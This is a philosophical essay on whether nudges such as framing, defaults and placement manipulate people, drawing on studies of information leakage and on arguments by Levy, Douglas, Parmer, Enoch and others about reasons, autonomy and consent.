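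Leong and colleagues also tested what happens when people have less need to infer anything from the frame. They recruited 364 people online, many of them fans of professional basketball, and asked them to judge a player described as having made 60% or missed 40% of his free throws. A fan should recognise this as very poor either way, since only six of the 122 players in that season's statistics did worse. The researchers' model put the framing effect at 2.27 points on the scale for people who got none of six basketball quiz questions right, and at 0.56 for those who got all six right. Basketball knowledge made no real difference to the framing effect when the same people judged a medical treatment, where the corresponding figures were 2.46 and 2.38 points.

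This is better evidence that inference matters in practice, because knowing about free throws seems unlikely to make "missed" a less unpleasant word. However, the pattern appeared only among women; men showed no framing effect for basketball at any level of knowledge. Leong and colleagues reply that their theory predicts the pattern only in groups that show a framing effect.

Doctors are harder for the theory to explain, since earlier studies found that they too respond to how treatment outcomes are framed. Leong and colleagues answer that the scenarios gave doctors too little detail to apply what they knew, and that an expert may still take a frame as a recommendation. Both replies are plausible, but together they make the theory harder to refute, because it can explain either result. It can say that experts who resist a frame had no need to infer anything from it, and that those who respond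 inferred something else, such as a recommendation.

The framing effect is hardly disputed, but its explanation is less settled. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), who studied people's sensitivity to leaked information, call the effect highly robust. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that traditional accounts entirely omit the listener's inferences about implicit meaning, but they still present the pleasant associations of "lean" and an inference about typical beef as alternative explanations. The two could also work together. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that pleasant associations might help lead someone to infer that a typical player is worse. They think these associations are unlikely to be the main explanation, because people draw similar inferences about dice and cups of water, which are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

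### Defaults as advice

An employee enrolled in a pension plan by default may reason that her employer would not have enrolled her unless it was a good idea. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested this explanation of default effects in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that the effects occur partly because a policy-maker's choice of default can reveal her attitudes. People expect her to set the default to what she would like them to do.

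People seem to infer different things from different defaults. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a pre-registered replication and extension with 602 Americans, added a version of the choice without a default. Participants thought that a default of not enrolling was closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. This makes sense, because many employers leave staff out of a plan without thinking about it, while an employer who enrolls everyone has gone to some trouble. Participants also drew inferences about the policy-maker's attitudes when she set no default. An employer who makes her staff choose for themselves may therefore also reveal something about her views, perhaps that she thinks the decision is personal.

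*Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments and a representative survey. Defaults were more informative when the interests of the person setting the default and the person choosing were closer together. Choosers took this into account at least to some extent, since their willingness to accept a default depended on how well those interests matched and on how good the available information was.

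Employees have some evidence about whether a pension default is good advice, because they can consider how their employer benefits from it. An employer who matches contributions pays more when more people join, so enrolling employees by default costs her money. Unless she gains in some other way, employees can take that default fairly seriously as advice. They have much less reason to trust a default that puts their savings into a fund run by the employer's sister company.

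In their second experiment, Altmann and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. If defaults worked only by conveying information, people should have followed both about equally often. Either people think defaults carry more information than they do, or something besides information makes people stick with them. Either possibility is a problem for a defense of defaults that depends wholly on leakage.

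Many defaults may also reveal less than people think because nobody set them with much care. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) reports on research by Margaret Neale, Julian Zlatev, Hajin Kim and David Daniels into what they call default neglect. They tested the assumption that reasonable people who want to influence others will use defaults, and found it was wrong. If many people who could set a helpful default never think to, a default is weaker evidence of what they believe. An employee might take the starting contribution rate on her form as expert advice when it only came with the payroll software.

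### Effort and attachment to the status quo

Two other causes could explain why people stay with a default, and neither requires them to learn anything from it. Leaving takes effort, even if only to find and return a form. The endowment effect may also make people reluctant to give up a default that they see as already theirs.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, tried to compare the three causes across earlier research. They combined 58 data sets covering 73,675 people, 41,952 of them from a single data set. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. But results varied greatly. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were negative and significant.

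Few of the original researchers had measured why people stayed with the default, so Jachimowicz and colleagues trained two people to read each study's design and rate how much each cause was likely to be involved. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to convey an endorsement, by 0.32 standard deviations for each point on a scale from 0 to 2. Defaults that seemed to represent the status quo had effects about 0.31 standard deviations larger than those that did not. Effort made no detectable difference.

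The finding that endorsement mattered and effort did not fits the leakage account. But the evidence about effort is weak, as Jachimowicz and colleagues warn, because the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to opt out. Governments and companies vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and then began to require a notarised statement. The extra effort probably affected how many people refused.

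The ratings were also guesses about other people's minds, and the two raters agreed only moderately about endorsement and effort. Even with all the ratings included, chance could not explain about 92% of the variation in results, compared with about 94% without them. So the analysis suggests that endorsement is one cause of default effects, but we can't use it to work out how much of the effect in a particular pension plan comes from endorsement.

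Different employees may also stay enrolled for different reasons. One reads the enrolment letter, assumes that the personnel department knows more about pensions than she does, and does not opt out. Another means to opt out but keeps putting it off. A third has never opened the letter, so she does not know about the default and cannot have inferred anything from it. All three appear in the enrolment figures as successes, but leakage helps to defend the employer's conduct only toward the first.

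An employer could find out how much leakage matters by telling everyone plainly whether she recommends the plan. They would then learn little more about her opinion from the default, so any effect it still had must have another cause. Similarly, if the surgeon has already said "I think you should have this operation", her patient learns almost nothing more about her opinion when she says "survive" instead of "die", so leakage is a poor explanation if the word still sways him.

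### When the speaker wants a particular answer

It is reasonable to treat a frame or a default as advice only if the speaker's choice of it depends on what she believes. The patient in the worked example was right to move from 50% to 64% because doubtful surgeons said "survival" less often than enthusiastic ones. Suppose the hospital starts paying surgeons for each operation, and the doubtful ones begin to say "survival" as often as the enthusiastic ones, 70% of the time. The word would no longer help a patient tell the two groups apart, and a patient who knew this would stay at 50%. The payments make it profitable to mislead patients who still trust the old pattern.

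Speakers do seem able to use frames in this way. Sher and McKenzie describe unpublished experiments with a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other is a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. People choose the certain option more often when they read about lives saved than when they read about deaths. Participants were more likely to describe the programmes in terms of lives saved when told to persuade someone to choose the certain option than when told to promote the gamble, so they could evidently predict which wording would work.

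In another version, participants said which programme they preferred and then described both to an imaginary committee, without being told to persuade it. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member could therefore learn something about a sincere speaker's preference from the speaker's wording. But a hired persuader would use the same words whatever he thought. Listeners who could not tell him from a sincere speaker would give him some of the trust that sincere speakers had earned.

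However, choosing words for their effect does not always mislead. Parmer's surgeon picks her frame to influence her patient, but she also thinks he should have the operation, so if he infers that she favours it, he is right. Her wording is a guide to her opinion only if she would have spoken differently about an operation she thought unwise; otherwise, he is right only by luck.

Even an honest leak has a drawback that open advice lacks. If the surgeon says that she recommends the operation, her patient can ask why, or whether she is paid for performing it. If he picks up her opinion from a single word, perhaps without noticing, he has no obvious occasion to ask. Her opinion then affects him without his asking the questions that might have shown him how much to trust it. Whether an implicit recommendation gives him a reason is a separate question.

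People can protect themselves to some extent by thinking about who set the default. In a 2013 version of their work, Altmann and colleagues concluded that defaults are unlikely to distort choices if people are well informed or reflect on the interests of whoever set them. A 2017 study by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, which Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, found that defaults are less effective when people distrust the person behind them. But people need some idea of those interests to reflect on them. A new employee who knows little about pensions has the most reason to rely on her employer's judgment and is also the least likely to know that the default fund pays the employer a commission.

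## Are nudges a way of giving reasons?

A patient who hears "90% survive" may correctly infer that his surgeon recommends the operation. An expert's recommendation is normally a reason to follow it, so the surgeon may have given him a reason even if neither of them thinks of it that way. Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, makes the same argument about most nudges. He rejects the objection's second premise, that an influence that works through a bias bypasses the person's deliberation. In his view, Thaler and Sunstein accept this premise, as their critics do, and argue only that such influences are unavoidable.

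Levy's argument has five steps.

1. A reason is a consideration for or against an action or a belief.
2. A mental process is a reasoning mechanism if its function is to respond to reasons according to their actual force, by making a person more or less inclined to act, or more or less confident.
3. Many automatic processes have this function, including those on which nudges act.
4. Defaults, frames and prominent positions act as implicit testimony. People take them as signs that somebody recommends an option, and a recommendation is evidence.
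5. A well-designed nudge therefore presents a reason to a process whose function is to respond to such reasons, so it does not bypass reasoning.

The function of a process is what it is for. A heart's function is to pump blood even when the heart is diseased, and a reasoning mechanism that goes wrong is likewise still a reasoning mechanism. The person also does not have to be aware of the reason. Levy concludes that most nudges bypass reasoning no more than philosophical arguments do.

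### Ballot papers and CT scans

Ballot order looks like a hard case for this view. The candidate listed first gains a small advantage, even though officials usually list the names alphabetically or by lot, so position is no guide to quality. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, a person who numbers them from top to bottom casts a "donkey vote". One estimate puts donkey votes at 0.7% of the total, which is enough to decide some seats. The philosopher John Doris uses ballot order as a central example of an influence that defeats a person's agency, because a voter who learned of it would not accept it as a reason for her vote.

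Levy agrees that a candidate's position on the ballot is no reason to vote for him. But he thinks voters probably respond to it because they take the order as an implicit recommendation, an explanation he borrows from psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. A friend who lists three good restaurants may well start with her favourite, so it is sensible to take the order into account. On a ballot, the same tendency misleads voters. Levy also rejects Doris's test, because people often have false theories about how they think. A voter's opinion of an influence is therefore a poor guide to whether she was reasoning when it affected her.

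Parmer is sympathetic to this argument but objects that the word "misfire" explains little until we know more about the process. A tobacco advertisement can make it salient that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy could call this a misfire too, but unless he has an independent account of what counts as one, he could describe any bad influence as a good process going wrong. The donkey vote shows the difficulty. Levy grants that some of these voters don't care who wins and that others are protesting against compulsory voting, so neither group has mistaken the order of candidates for advice.

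Levy's other main example is a 2005 study by Scott Aberegg, Edward Haponik and Peter Terry. They described a patient to lung specialists, and 54% said they would order a CT scan. Other specialists read that the scan had already been ordered but not yet done, and only 29% cancelled it. If the existing order had made no difference, about 46% should have cancelled. Aberegg and his colleagues attributed the gap to bias, because they thought clinical information alone should determine whether to scan.

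Levy replies that another doctor's decision is also evidence. Philosophers call it higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what the rest of the evidence supports. This is a good reply, especially since the specialists split almost evenly on the case, so a colleague's opinion could reasonably decide it. But it shows only that the doctors may have been reasoning well. A doctor might also leave the order alone because she would feel more to blame for cancelling a useful scan than for never ordering it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling another group of doctors that a clerk had ordered the scan by mistake. If these doctors also left it in place, they could not be deferring to a colleague's judgment.

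Levy gives a similar answer to the finding that people rely more on heuristics when they are tired, stressed or doing several things at once. Critics take this as a sign that defaults exploit laziness. Levy points out that people should give more weight to advice when they know less than the adviser, and a tired person is temporarily less expert. However, this justifies trusting a default only if someone competent chose it, which is harder for a tired person to check.

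### Are automatic processes too rigid or out of date?

Critics give two further arguments that automatic processes do not reason. First, the processes seem inflexible, because they do not respond to what the person otherwise knows. For example, two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after a person has measured them. Second, the processes seem suited to an older world. Our ancestors could not keep food for long, so it made sense to eat it at once, but the same preference for the present is a poor guide to saving for retirement.

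Levy says responses to conscious arguments can be just as inflexible. Many people cannot find the flaw in a clever argument against climate science, or in the argument that they might be brains in vats, yet they know the conclusion is false. The argument still seems powerful, much as the lines still look unequal. In both cases the rest of the mind can overrule the impression. Levy thinks people routinely overrule nudges as well, and notes that ballot order strongly affects only voters who know little about the candidates.

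Later evidence gives him some support. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, reviewed research on when nudges work and concluded that nobody can nudge people into something they do not want. They also found that the effects did not depend on whether the nudge was transparent or on people's mode of thinking, which counts against Bovens's claim that nudges work better when people are unaware of them. The review is less reassuring about the new employee who has no view about pensions, because that employee has no preference for the nudge to conflict with.

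Levy concedes more to the worry that our minds are outdated. He accepts that people fear terrorism too much and heart disease too little, partly because striking news reports affect them more than dull statistics. But he attributes these errors to poor inputs rather than to the process itself. Careful deliberation also fails when it relies on false news, and nobody concludes from this that deliberation is not reasoning. The remedy in both cases is better information, which for automatic processes means arranging choices so that the best options appear recommended.

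Levy argues that refusing to nudge, rather than nudging, threatens autonomy. He says that bad defaults and badly designed surroundings undermine autonomy by giving people bad reasons, much as lies do, and that someone who refuses to correct these defaults and surroundings leaves people with those reasons. He even suggests that we may have an obligation to nudge.

The reversal goes too far, because it treats accidents and deliberate influence alike. If a prominent position is a kind of testimony, someone must be giving it. Suppose a diner takes the cake at eye level. If it was there only because that shelf was easiest to restock, he has misread an accident. If the manager put it there to get rid of stale cake, he can complain that she misled him. Levy denies that threats to autonomy are more serious when someone intends them. Critics such as Hausman and Welch disagree, and the psychology does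 not settle the question.

Defending people's rationality can also weaken the case for nudging. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer (2015) does not object to nudges as such, but he objects to Thaler and Sunstein justifying them by people's lack of rationality. He thinks this justification blames individual minds, distracts attention from institutions that profit from steering people, and makes education look hopeless. Levy avoids the first two faults, since he blames corporations and poor design for the bad inputs. But if people's minds are basically sound, an employer could also help her staff by teaching them about pensions, and Levy's argument gives her no reason to prefer a default.

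### Heuristics and rational agency

Victor Kumar, whose 2016 paper Levy discusses at length, agrees that some automatic processes are intelligent but denies that nudges act on them. He calls an influence a "bump" if it acts on sophisticated unconscious learning, such as the ability to pick up statistical regularities. He reserves "nudge" for influences that use simple heuristics and biases, and he thinks nudges in this sense bypass reasoning.

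Levy accepts the psychological distinction but denies that it matters morally. In his view, conscious reflection consists of many rigid processes, which attention draws on repeatedly. A nudge always engages several of them too, so its target has some flexibility. But Levy adds that reflection is often more flexible, because it draws on more processes for longer. Kumar's distinction could therefore still hold as a difference of degree between influences that give a person many chances to catch a mistake and those that give her few.

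Some of Levy's evidence fits bumps better than nudges. He cites a study in which expert handball players chose worse options when they had more time to think. Their quick judgments were good because they had trained for years. A new employee filling in a pension form has no such training, so the study gives her little reason to trust her first reaction.

Andreas Schmidt defended nudging in 2019 with a different idea of rationality, which Douglas sets out in detail. On this "ecological" view, a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably achieves a person's ends, given her psychology and the kind of environment she is in. Taking the first acceptable option can be rational, even though it ignores relevant information. Changing the environment can also make a person's decisions more rational. For example, if a diner wants to live to see his grandchildren and takes the first acceptable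 dish, he decides more rationally when that dish is fruit.

Douglas points out that Schmidt is answering two complaints: that nudges use irrational processes, and that they make people less rational than they would otherwise have been. A nudge could use an irrational process without making people less rational, by redirecting an irrational habit that would have operated anyway.

It may seem strange that moving a bowl of fruit can make a diner more rational while his mind stays the same. Schmidt could reply that a reader also does better when somebody turns on a lamp. But a lamp helps her with any book, while moving the fruit helps only diners whose goals the manager has guessed correctly. If a diner cares most about enjoying his lunch, the same change makes his habit less reliable and so, on Schmidt's view, less rational. Douglas also mentions Grant Rozeboom's worry that a nudge may improve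 someone's rationality and still fail to recognise her authority over her own decisions.

### Nudges to reason

Levy first developed his defense for a narrower class of influences. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), he defines a "nudge to reason" as one that changes people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. His main example is the choice of who delivers a correction. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that a correction of a myth about Barack Obama's policies worked on conservatives when a conservative think tank supplied it and a conservative news channel reported it. When both sources were liberal, conservatives' attitudes to Obama became more negative. Adam Berinsky found that Republican corrections of myths about Obama's health reform convinced people on both sides.

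Levy argues that people are right to consider the source of a claim. A speaker who shares their values is less likely to exploit them, and one who admits something against his own interests has probably seen strong evidence for it. Levy concludes that filtering testimony in this way is part of reasoning, even though a policy-maker who picks a messenger the audience will trust seems to exploit a bias, since the facts are the same whoever reports them.

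In this paper, Levy counts a process as part of reasoning when it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, so it isn't enough that the process evolved. He considers a process that raises many false alarms because, in our ancestors' world, missing a danger did much more harm than a needless fright. He says this process is an adaptation, but probably not one for reasoning, because it does not track the truth.

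This exception could matter a lot for defaults. If people stick with defaults because they tend to follow good advice, an employer who sets one engages their reasoning. But the tendency to stick with defaults might instead exist to save effort, or to avoid blame for changing things. It could then be useful without tracking which options are good, and Levy's own test would exclude it. Defaults have larger effects when they seem to convey an endorsement, which suggests that both kinds of process may be at work.

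In *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, Keeling (2017) argues that an influence can respect a person's reasoning mechanisms and still deceive her. In his example, two pieces of evidence bear on a choice between A and B. Either piece alone favours A, but both together favour B. A concrete case would be a guest who would enjoy a party with either of two friends but not with both, because they quarrel. If the host wants her to come and mentions only one of them, she reasons well and accepts. Keeling says that someone who leaves out evidence in this way exploits the other person's deliberation without subverting it.

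He also imagines a law that makes a partisan newspaper print some arguments for the other side, so that its readers become more receptive to other sources. Keeling thinks the law disrespects the readers because it assumes they could not have judged for themselves which newspaper to trust. Levy replies in *Nudges to reason* that readers can skip the extra articles, and that any complaint about unwanted information applies equally to unwanted arguments. Levy seems right about this case, provided the newspaper does not hide where the articles come from.

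The party is a better example for Keeling, and Levy largely concedes the point. He agrees that nudges to reason may threaten autonomy even if they do not bypass reasoning, but adds that people can also use arguments to deceive. This answers critics who think nudging is worse than arguing simply because of the mental processes involved. It does not defend a particular nudger accused of deception, since an argument can be manipulative too.

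### Recognising a recommendation

Levy's fourth step requires people to respond to recommendations, and Douglas doubts that they typically do. He accepts that a nudge usually expresses a recommendation, because the nudger usually thinks people have reason to choose what she promotes. But someone can correctly take a thing to be a recommendation without recognising it as one. Douglas imagines a woman who takes every receipt she finds on the ground as a hint to visit the shop that issued it. Even if somebody once drops a receipt as a hint, she has not recognised it, because she would have taken the receipt that way anyway.

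To recognise the cafeteria manager's recommendation, diners would have to be somewhat sensitive to whether she is making one. If they were, they would respond less to fruit placed at eye level only to save time on restocking. Douglas cites a field experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues at a train station, where moving healthy food somewhere more prominent worked equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives. Only three of 91 nudged people could correctly identify the nudge afterwards. Douglas infers that people probably respond to the food's prominence and not to anyone's reasons for putting it there.

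The experiment does not quite show this. Customers may already have assumed that the shop was recommending the food, so they would have learned nothing new from the disclosure. Telling some of them that the position was random would be a more revealing test. If they still bought the healthy food as often, that would count against Levy's explanation. The experiments on information leakage suggest that his explanation is better supported for frames and defaults than for food placement.

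Douglas then offers Levy another way to make the argument. Perhaps the fruit's position conveys "you have reason to eat this", and diners respond only if they do have a reason. Seeing the fruit might prompt a diner to consider, perhaps unconsciously, whether he wants it. Douglas knows of no evidence that nudges typically work like this, but de Ridder and colleagues conclude that preferences limit what a nudge can do, which suggests some such filter.

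But this version might also permit drugging people without their consent. In a variant of Douglas's cafeteria spray, prisoners drink too little because their cafeteria is cool. The staff spray the air with a hormone that causes thirst, which the body also makes when it is short of water. They tell the prisoners about the spray, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. Suppose the hormone works much better on prisoners who are more dehydrated. The staff act because they think the prisoners have reason to drink, and the prisoners respond in line with that reason. By the standard used to defend the fruit nudge, the staff have given the prisoners a reason.

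Schmidt's defense seems to allow the spray too. Thirst normally helps people achieve their ends, and the drug makes it do so more reliably in a cool room. Yet many people would say that the staff fail to treat the prisoners as rational. A defender of nudging must either find a relevant difference between nudges and the spray or accept that someone who gives people such a drug can still be treating them as rational agents.

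One possible difference is that thirst signals the body's need for water. A drug that produces thirst regardless of that need would give a false signal, much like a false statement. But this reply does not work in Douglas's version, where the drug mostly amplifies a signal that is already correct. It may be better to accept that the drug can give the prisoners a reason and to object to it on other grounds, such as their right to bodily integrity. Levy could then no longer show that an influence is permissible just by showing that it gives people a reason.

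### The grocer's honest customers

Parmer also argues that people can reason well when someone nudges them. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh every consideration, so a good rule must be one that people can use. For example, counting an option's good and bad features can predict its quality better than a more elaborate statistical method when there are many features that tend to go together. Parmer adds that good reasoners must also be able to drop a rule when they see a stronger reason against following it, or a reason to think it does not apply.

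Parmer derives three requirements for responsible nudging. The rule the nudge activates should be a good one for the situation. It should draw on what the person herself regards as a reason. And she should be able to stop following it if she sees reason to do something else. When Parmer wrote, he knew of no study that had directly tested whether people can do this.

The second requirement separates Parmer from Levy. Suppose the order of names on a ballot matched the quality of the candidates, but the voters did not know this. Parmer would still deny that "choose the first name" was a good rule for them to reason with, because they would not see a candidate's place on the ballot as a reason to choose her. Levy does not require people to recognise their reasons as reasons. Parmer's view better explains why a voter might be embarrassed to learn that she had chosen a candidate for being listed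 first, while Levy's allows for people often being unable to say what good evidence they have used.

A nudge that meets all three requirements may still be manipulative. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and less profitable ones by the tills. The snacks cost about the same, but the profitable ones are worse. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. This is a sensible way to buy a snack, it depends on their own view of what is good enough, and they could keep looking. The grocer planned for these customers to leave with a worse snack even though they reason well.

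Parmer calls this manipulative, and plausibly objectionable. The grocer does not need to disrupt his customers' thinking, because his plan works better when they guide themselves normally. This resembles Renzo's view that a manipulator depends on his victim's ability to respond to reasons. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves his customers' self-guidance intact but uses it to undermine their autonomy in some other respect. He does not settle which respect, and a critic could reply that the only harm to the customers is a slightly disappointing snack, though more would be at stake if the product were an expensive pension fund.

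### Engaging reasoning, giving a good reason, and caring about it

The defense that nudges give reasons can conflate three claims about an influence: that it engages the person's reasoning, that it gives her a good reason, and that the influencer cares whether the reason is good.

Engaging someone's reasoning, giving them a good reason, and caring whether the reason is good do not always go together. The grocer engages his customers' reasoning, but his display gives them no good reason to prefer the worse snacks, and he does not care whether it does. An employer may sincerely enrol her staff in a plan that she has badly misjudged. She cares whether they have good reason to stay, but her recommendation is a poor guide. A broker may tell a client, truthfully, that one fund charges half as much as another, only because he earns a commission on the cheaper one. He gives her an excellent reason,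 but he would have given her a bad one if that had earned him the commission.

Psychology can support only the claim about engagement. Suppose three patients think exactly alike. Each hears "90% survive", infers that his surgeon favours the operation, and agrees to it. The first surgeon chose those words because she favours the operation. The second has doubts but must follow a hospital rule about wording. The third favours the operation, but she is paid for each one she performs and so would have said the same about a useless one.

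The wording engages the reasoning of all three patients equally, but it is good evidence of the surgeon's opinion only in the first case. No experiment on the patients could reveal this, because the difference lies in the hospital's rules and in what each surgeon would have said in other circumstances. Even a surgeon's sincere opinion is a good reason to have the operation only if the surgeon is competent to judge.

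If Levy's psychology is right, the second premise of the objection fails for many nudges, and critics cannot call them manipulative just because they work through fast thinking. But this mainly affects accounts that define manipulation as bypassing reason. Noggle can still ask whether the surgeon induced a mistake, and Klenk can ask whether she cared about revealing the patient's reasons to him. Levy accepts that lies do not bypass reasoning either, so he defends only "well designed" nudges. Whether a pension default is well designed depends on the plan's fees and returns and on why the employer chose it, not on how her staff came to leave the form blank.

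## Can consent, endorsement or benefit make manipulation permissible?

A defender of nudging can accept the first three premises of the objection and still reject the fourth, which says that manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them. Suppose the surgeon does manipulate her patient by saying "90% survive." She might answer that he agreed to let her steer him, that he is better off, or that he would thank her if he knew. A government that nudges its citizens might add that they voted for it. The strength of these answers depends on how wrong manipulation is and why.

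### Degrees of wrongness

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. In one version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's Irving and Tonya example, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the FBI interrogator who must find it before it explodes. If manipulating her is the only way to find the bomb, an absolute ban on manipulation would require him to let it go off. Such a ban is about as hard to accept as Kant's view that lying is always wrong.

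If manipulation is only pro tanto wrong, Irving may manipulate Tonya, but something still counts against it, so he should use an honest method if one would work as well. A weaker view holds that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that some circumstances cancel the presumption altogether. If the bomb cancels it, Irving has no reason to look for an honest method.

That seems too lenient on Irving, but it is right about a chess player who sets a trap or a playwright who works on the audience's fears, since neither has anything to make up for. The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that some manipulation is not wrong at all, and that other considerations may outweigh the wrongness of the rest.

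In another version of the story, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably forgive him but might also think he should have tried to talk to her first. This suggests he had a good enough excuse for doing something that was still somewhat wrong.

The difference affects what a nudger has to show. The employer in the pension case has nothing to justify if her employees' consent cancels the presumption. If she relies on the benefit to them, she must also show that she could not have achieved it openly, for example with a form that requires them to tick yes or no.

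In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This may be true of manipulation in general, especially since Cohen uses the word for many harmless ways of putting people at ease. But an employer whose default exploits her staff still has to answer for the exploitation.

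### What could be wrong with helping someone?

Harm cannot explain what is wrong with a manipulative nudge that leaves people healthier or richer, so critics usually say that manipulation undermines autonomy.

The philosopher Sarah Buss challenged this explanation in 2005, in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. She points out that manipulators usually leave the choice to their victim and depend on the victim to make it. She also denies that an autonomous person would always refuse to be manipulated. Courtship, for instance, involves a good deal of manipulation, and people would not want to do without it.

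Her critics can reply that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve the goals they have chosen, and so reduce their autonomy in some way. They can also say that the manipulation people welcome in romance is not the wrongful sort. Both replies are reasonable in general, but they give little reason to object to the best nudges. An employee who wants to save, understands the plan and stays in it through inertia has no false belief about it, and nobody has pressured her.

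In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch tries to explain what is missing even then. He separates two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty means having the final say over what happens in one's own life, and non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments. A committed dieter who gives in to a dessert has sovereignty but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, the dieter keeps to his diet but loses his say.

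A good nudge seems to preserve both a person's sovereignty and the fit between their choices and their commitments. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but is weak-willed near bacon, and that the owner of his cafeteria places the bacon away from eye level to help him. He can still take it, so he has sovereignty. If he doesn't take it, his lunch also fits his commitments. But according to Enoch, he lacks the right connection between the two, because he kept to his commitments largely as a result of where the owner put the bacon, not by using his final say well.

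Enoch borrows this structure from a theory of knowledge. A man who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but he does not know the time, because his reason is not what made him right. Enoch's own comparison is with a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke, where the archer's skill likewise does not explain the success.

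On this view, autonomy comes in degrees. A default that almost nobody leaves reduces people's autonomy more than one that changes a few decisions, because it explains more of what they do. Enoch also uses explanation to account for why intention matters. If the owner had moved the bacon for an unrelated reason, its position would have had the same effect, but people explaining the customer's lunch would usually have no reason to mention it. This part is less secure, since what people mention in an explanation depends on what interests them, and it is odd for someone's autonomy to depend on that. Enoch accepts some dependence on context and leaves the details open.

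Plain information is a harder case for Enoch. If the owner tells him that a stew contains bacon and he avoids it, her remark helps to explain his choice too. Enoch replies that the way she told him makes no difference to the explanation, and that she gave him something to reason about, whereas a nudge arguably bypasses his reasoning. But this contrast relies on the second premise of the original objection, which Levy rejects. If employees treat a default as a recommendation, as Levy claims, it also gives them something to reason about. Enoch would then need another way to distinguish a default from a helpful remark.

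Enoch concludes that an effective nudge nearly always reduces autonomy to some degree, but not that nudging is always wrong, even pro tanto. He thinks whether it is wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other. Suppose someone knows that his partner is more agreeable after a good meal, so he waits until after dinner to suggest his favourite holiday destination. Enoch thinks partners usually owe it to each other not to bypass one another's reasoning entirely, though they may smile while they ask. If he is right, the surgeon's nudge needs more justification than the cafeteria manager's, because a patient relies on his surgeon for an honest account of his chances and a diner doesn't rely on the manager in that way.

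On Renzo's explanation, a manipulator makes someone's own agency a tool for the manipulator's ends. He thinks this applies even when the manipulation is for that person's good, writing, "I am still imposing my end on you." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that such a manipulator takes her happiness as his end but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

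This is a good description of a friend who manipulates someone into a career she never wanted. It is less convincing about Tonya and her abusive partner, because leaving him was her own decision. Renzo can say that Irving still made her carry out the decision whether or not she now wanted to, and that this was an imposition. But if Tonya had asked Irving beforehand to stop her by any trick, it would be hard to find anything he had imposed.

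Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and she supports this view with examples of innocent manipulation from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, objects that people disagree about the ethics of manipulative tactics in these areas, so her intuitions about them prove little. It also argues that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default.

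Gibert's view would make the nudging debate more concrete, because a critic would have to name the right that a nudge infringes. A patient plausibly has a right to the information he needs for informed consent, and the surgeon may infringe it if she never mentions the deaths. It is hard to think of a right that a manager infringes by putting apples at eye level. But a critic could invent a right to fit any case, such as a right to an unplanned lunch counter. Gibert therefore has to rely on rights that we have independent grounds to recognise, and show that one of them is infringed whenever manipulation is clearly wrong.

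### Consent

Consent is the easiest justification to understand. Suppose a smoker asks a friend to trick her out of smoking by any means he likes. He knows she is vain, so he exaggerates what cigarettes do to skin, and she smokes less. He has manipulated her, but she can hardly complain, since she asked him to.

Most explanations of why manipulation is wrong would excuse him. People can waive many of their rights, so he has probably infringed none of hers. Both the goal and the plan for reaching it are hers. Enoch would say that she has still lost a little autonomy, because resisting the cigarettes unaided would have been a greater achievement. But Enoch thinks that many nudges people know about and consent to are not even pro tanto wrong. Her decision to ask for help is also a large part of why she smokes less.

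Her consent is unusually good because she chose the goal and the friend, knows roughly what he will do, and can tell him to stop. If she does, his permission ends, and if he carried on in secret he would be in much the same position as the son who took the dessert. It is harder to say what he should do if she had warned him at the start to ignore any such request, because he would then have to override one of her decisions to respect the other.

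A vote for a government that promises to nudge is much weaker consent. The voter chooses between parties with hundreds of policies, and may have picked this one for its plans for schools. She does not know which nudges it will use, she cannot withdraw until the next election, and she cannot avoid a nudge from the tax office by taking her return elsewhere. People who voted for the other party did not consent at all. Enoch describes a cafeteria where consent is clearer, because a notice at the entrance says that the salads are at eye level and the plates are small. Anyone who reads the notice and goes in has agreed to something fairly specific, and can eat elsewhere tomorrow.

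A vote may still give a government authority to nudge, just as it gives authority to tax people who voted against the tax. But this authority does not come from each citizen's consent, so a government that relies on it needs an argument about political legitimacy.

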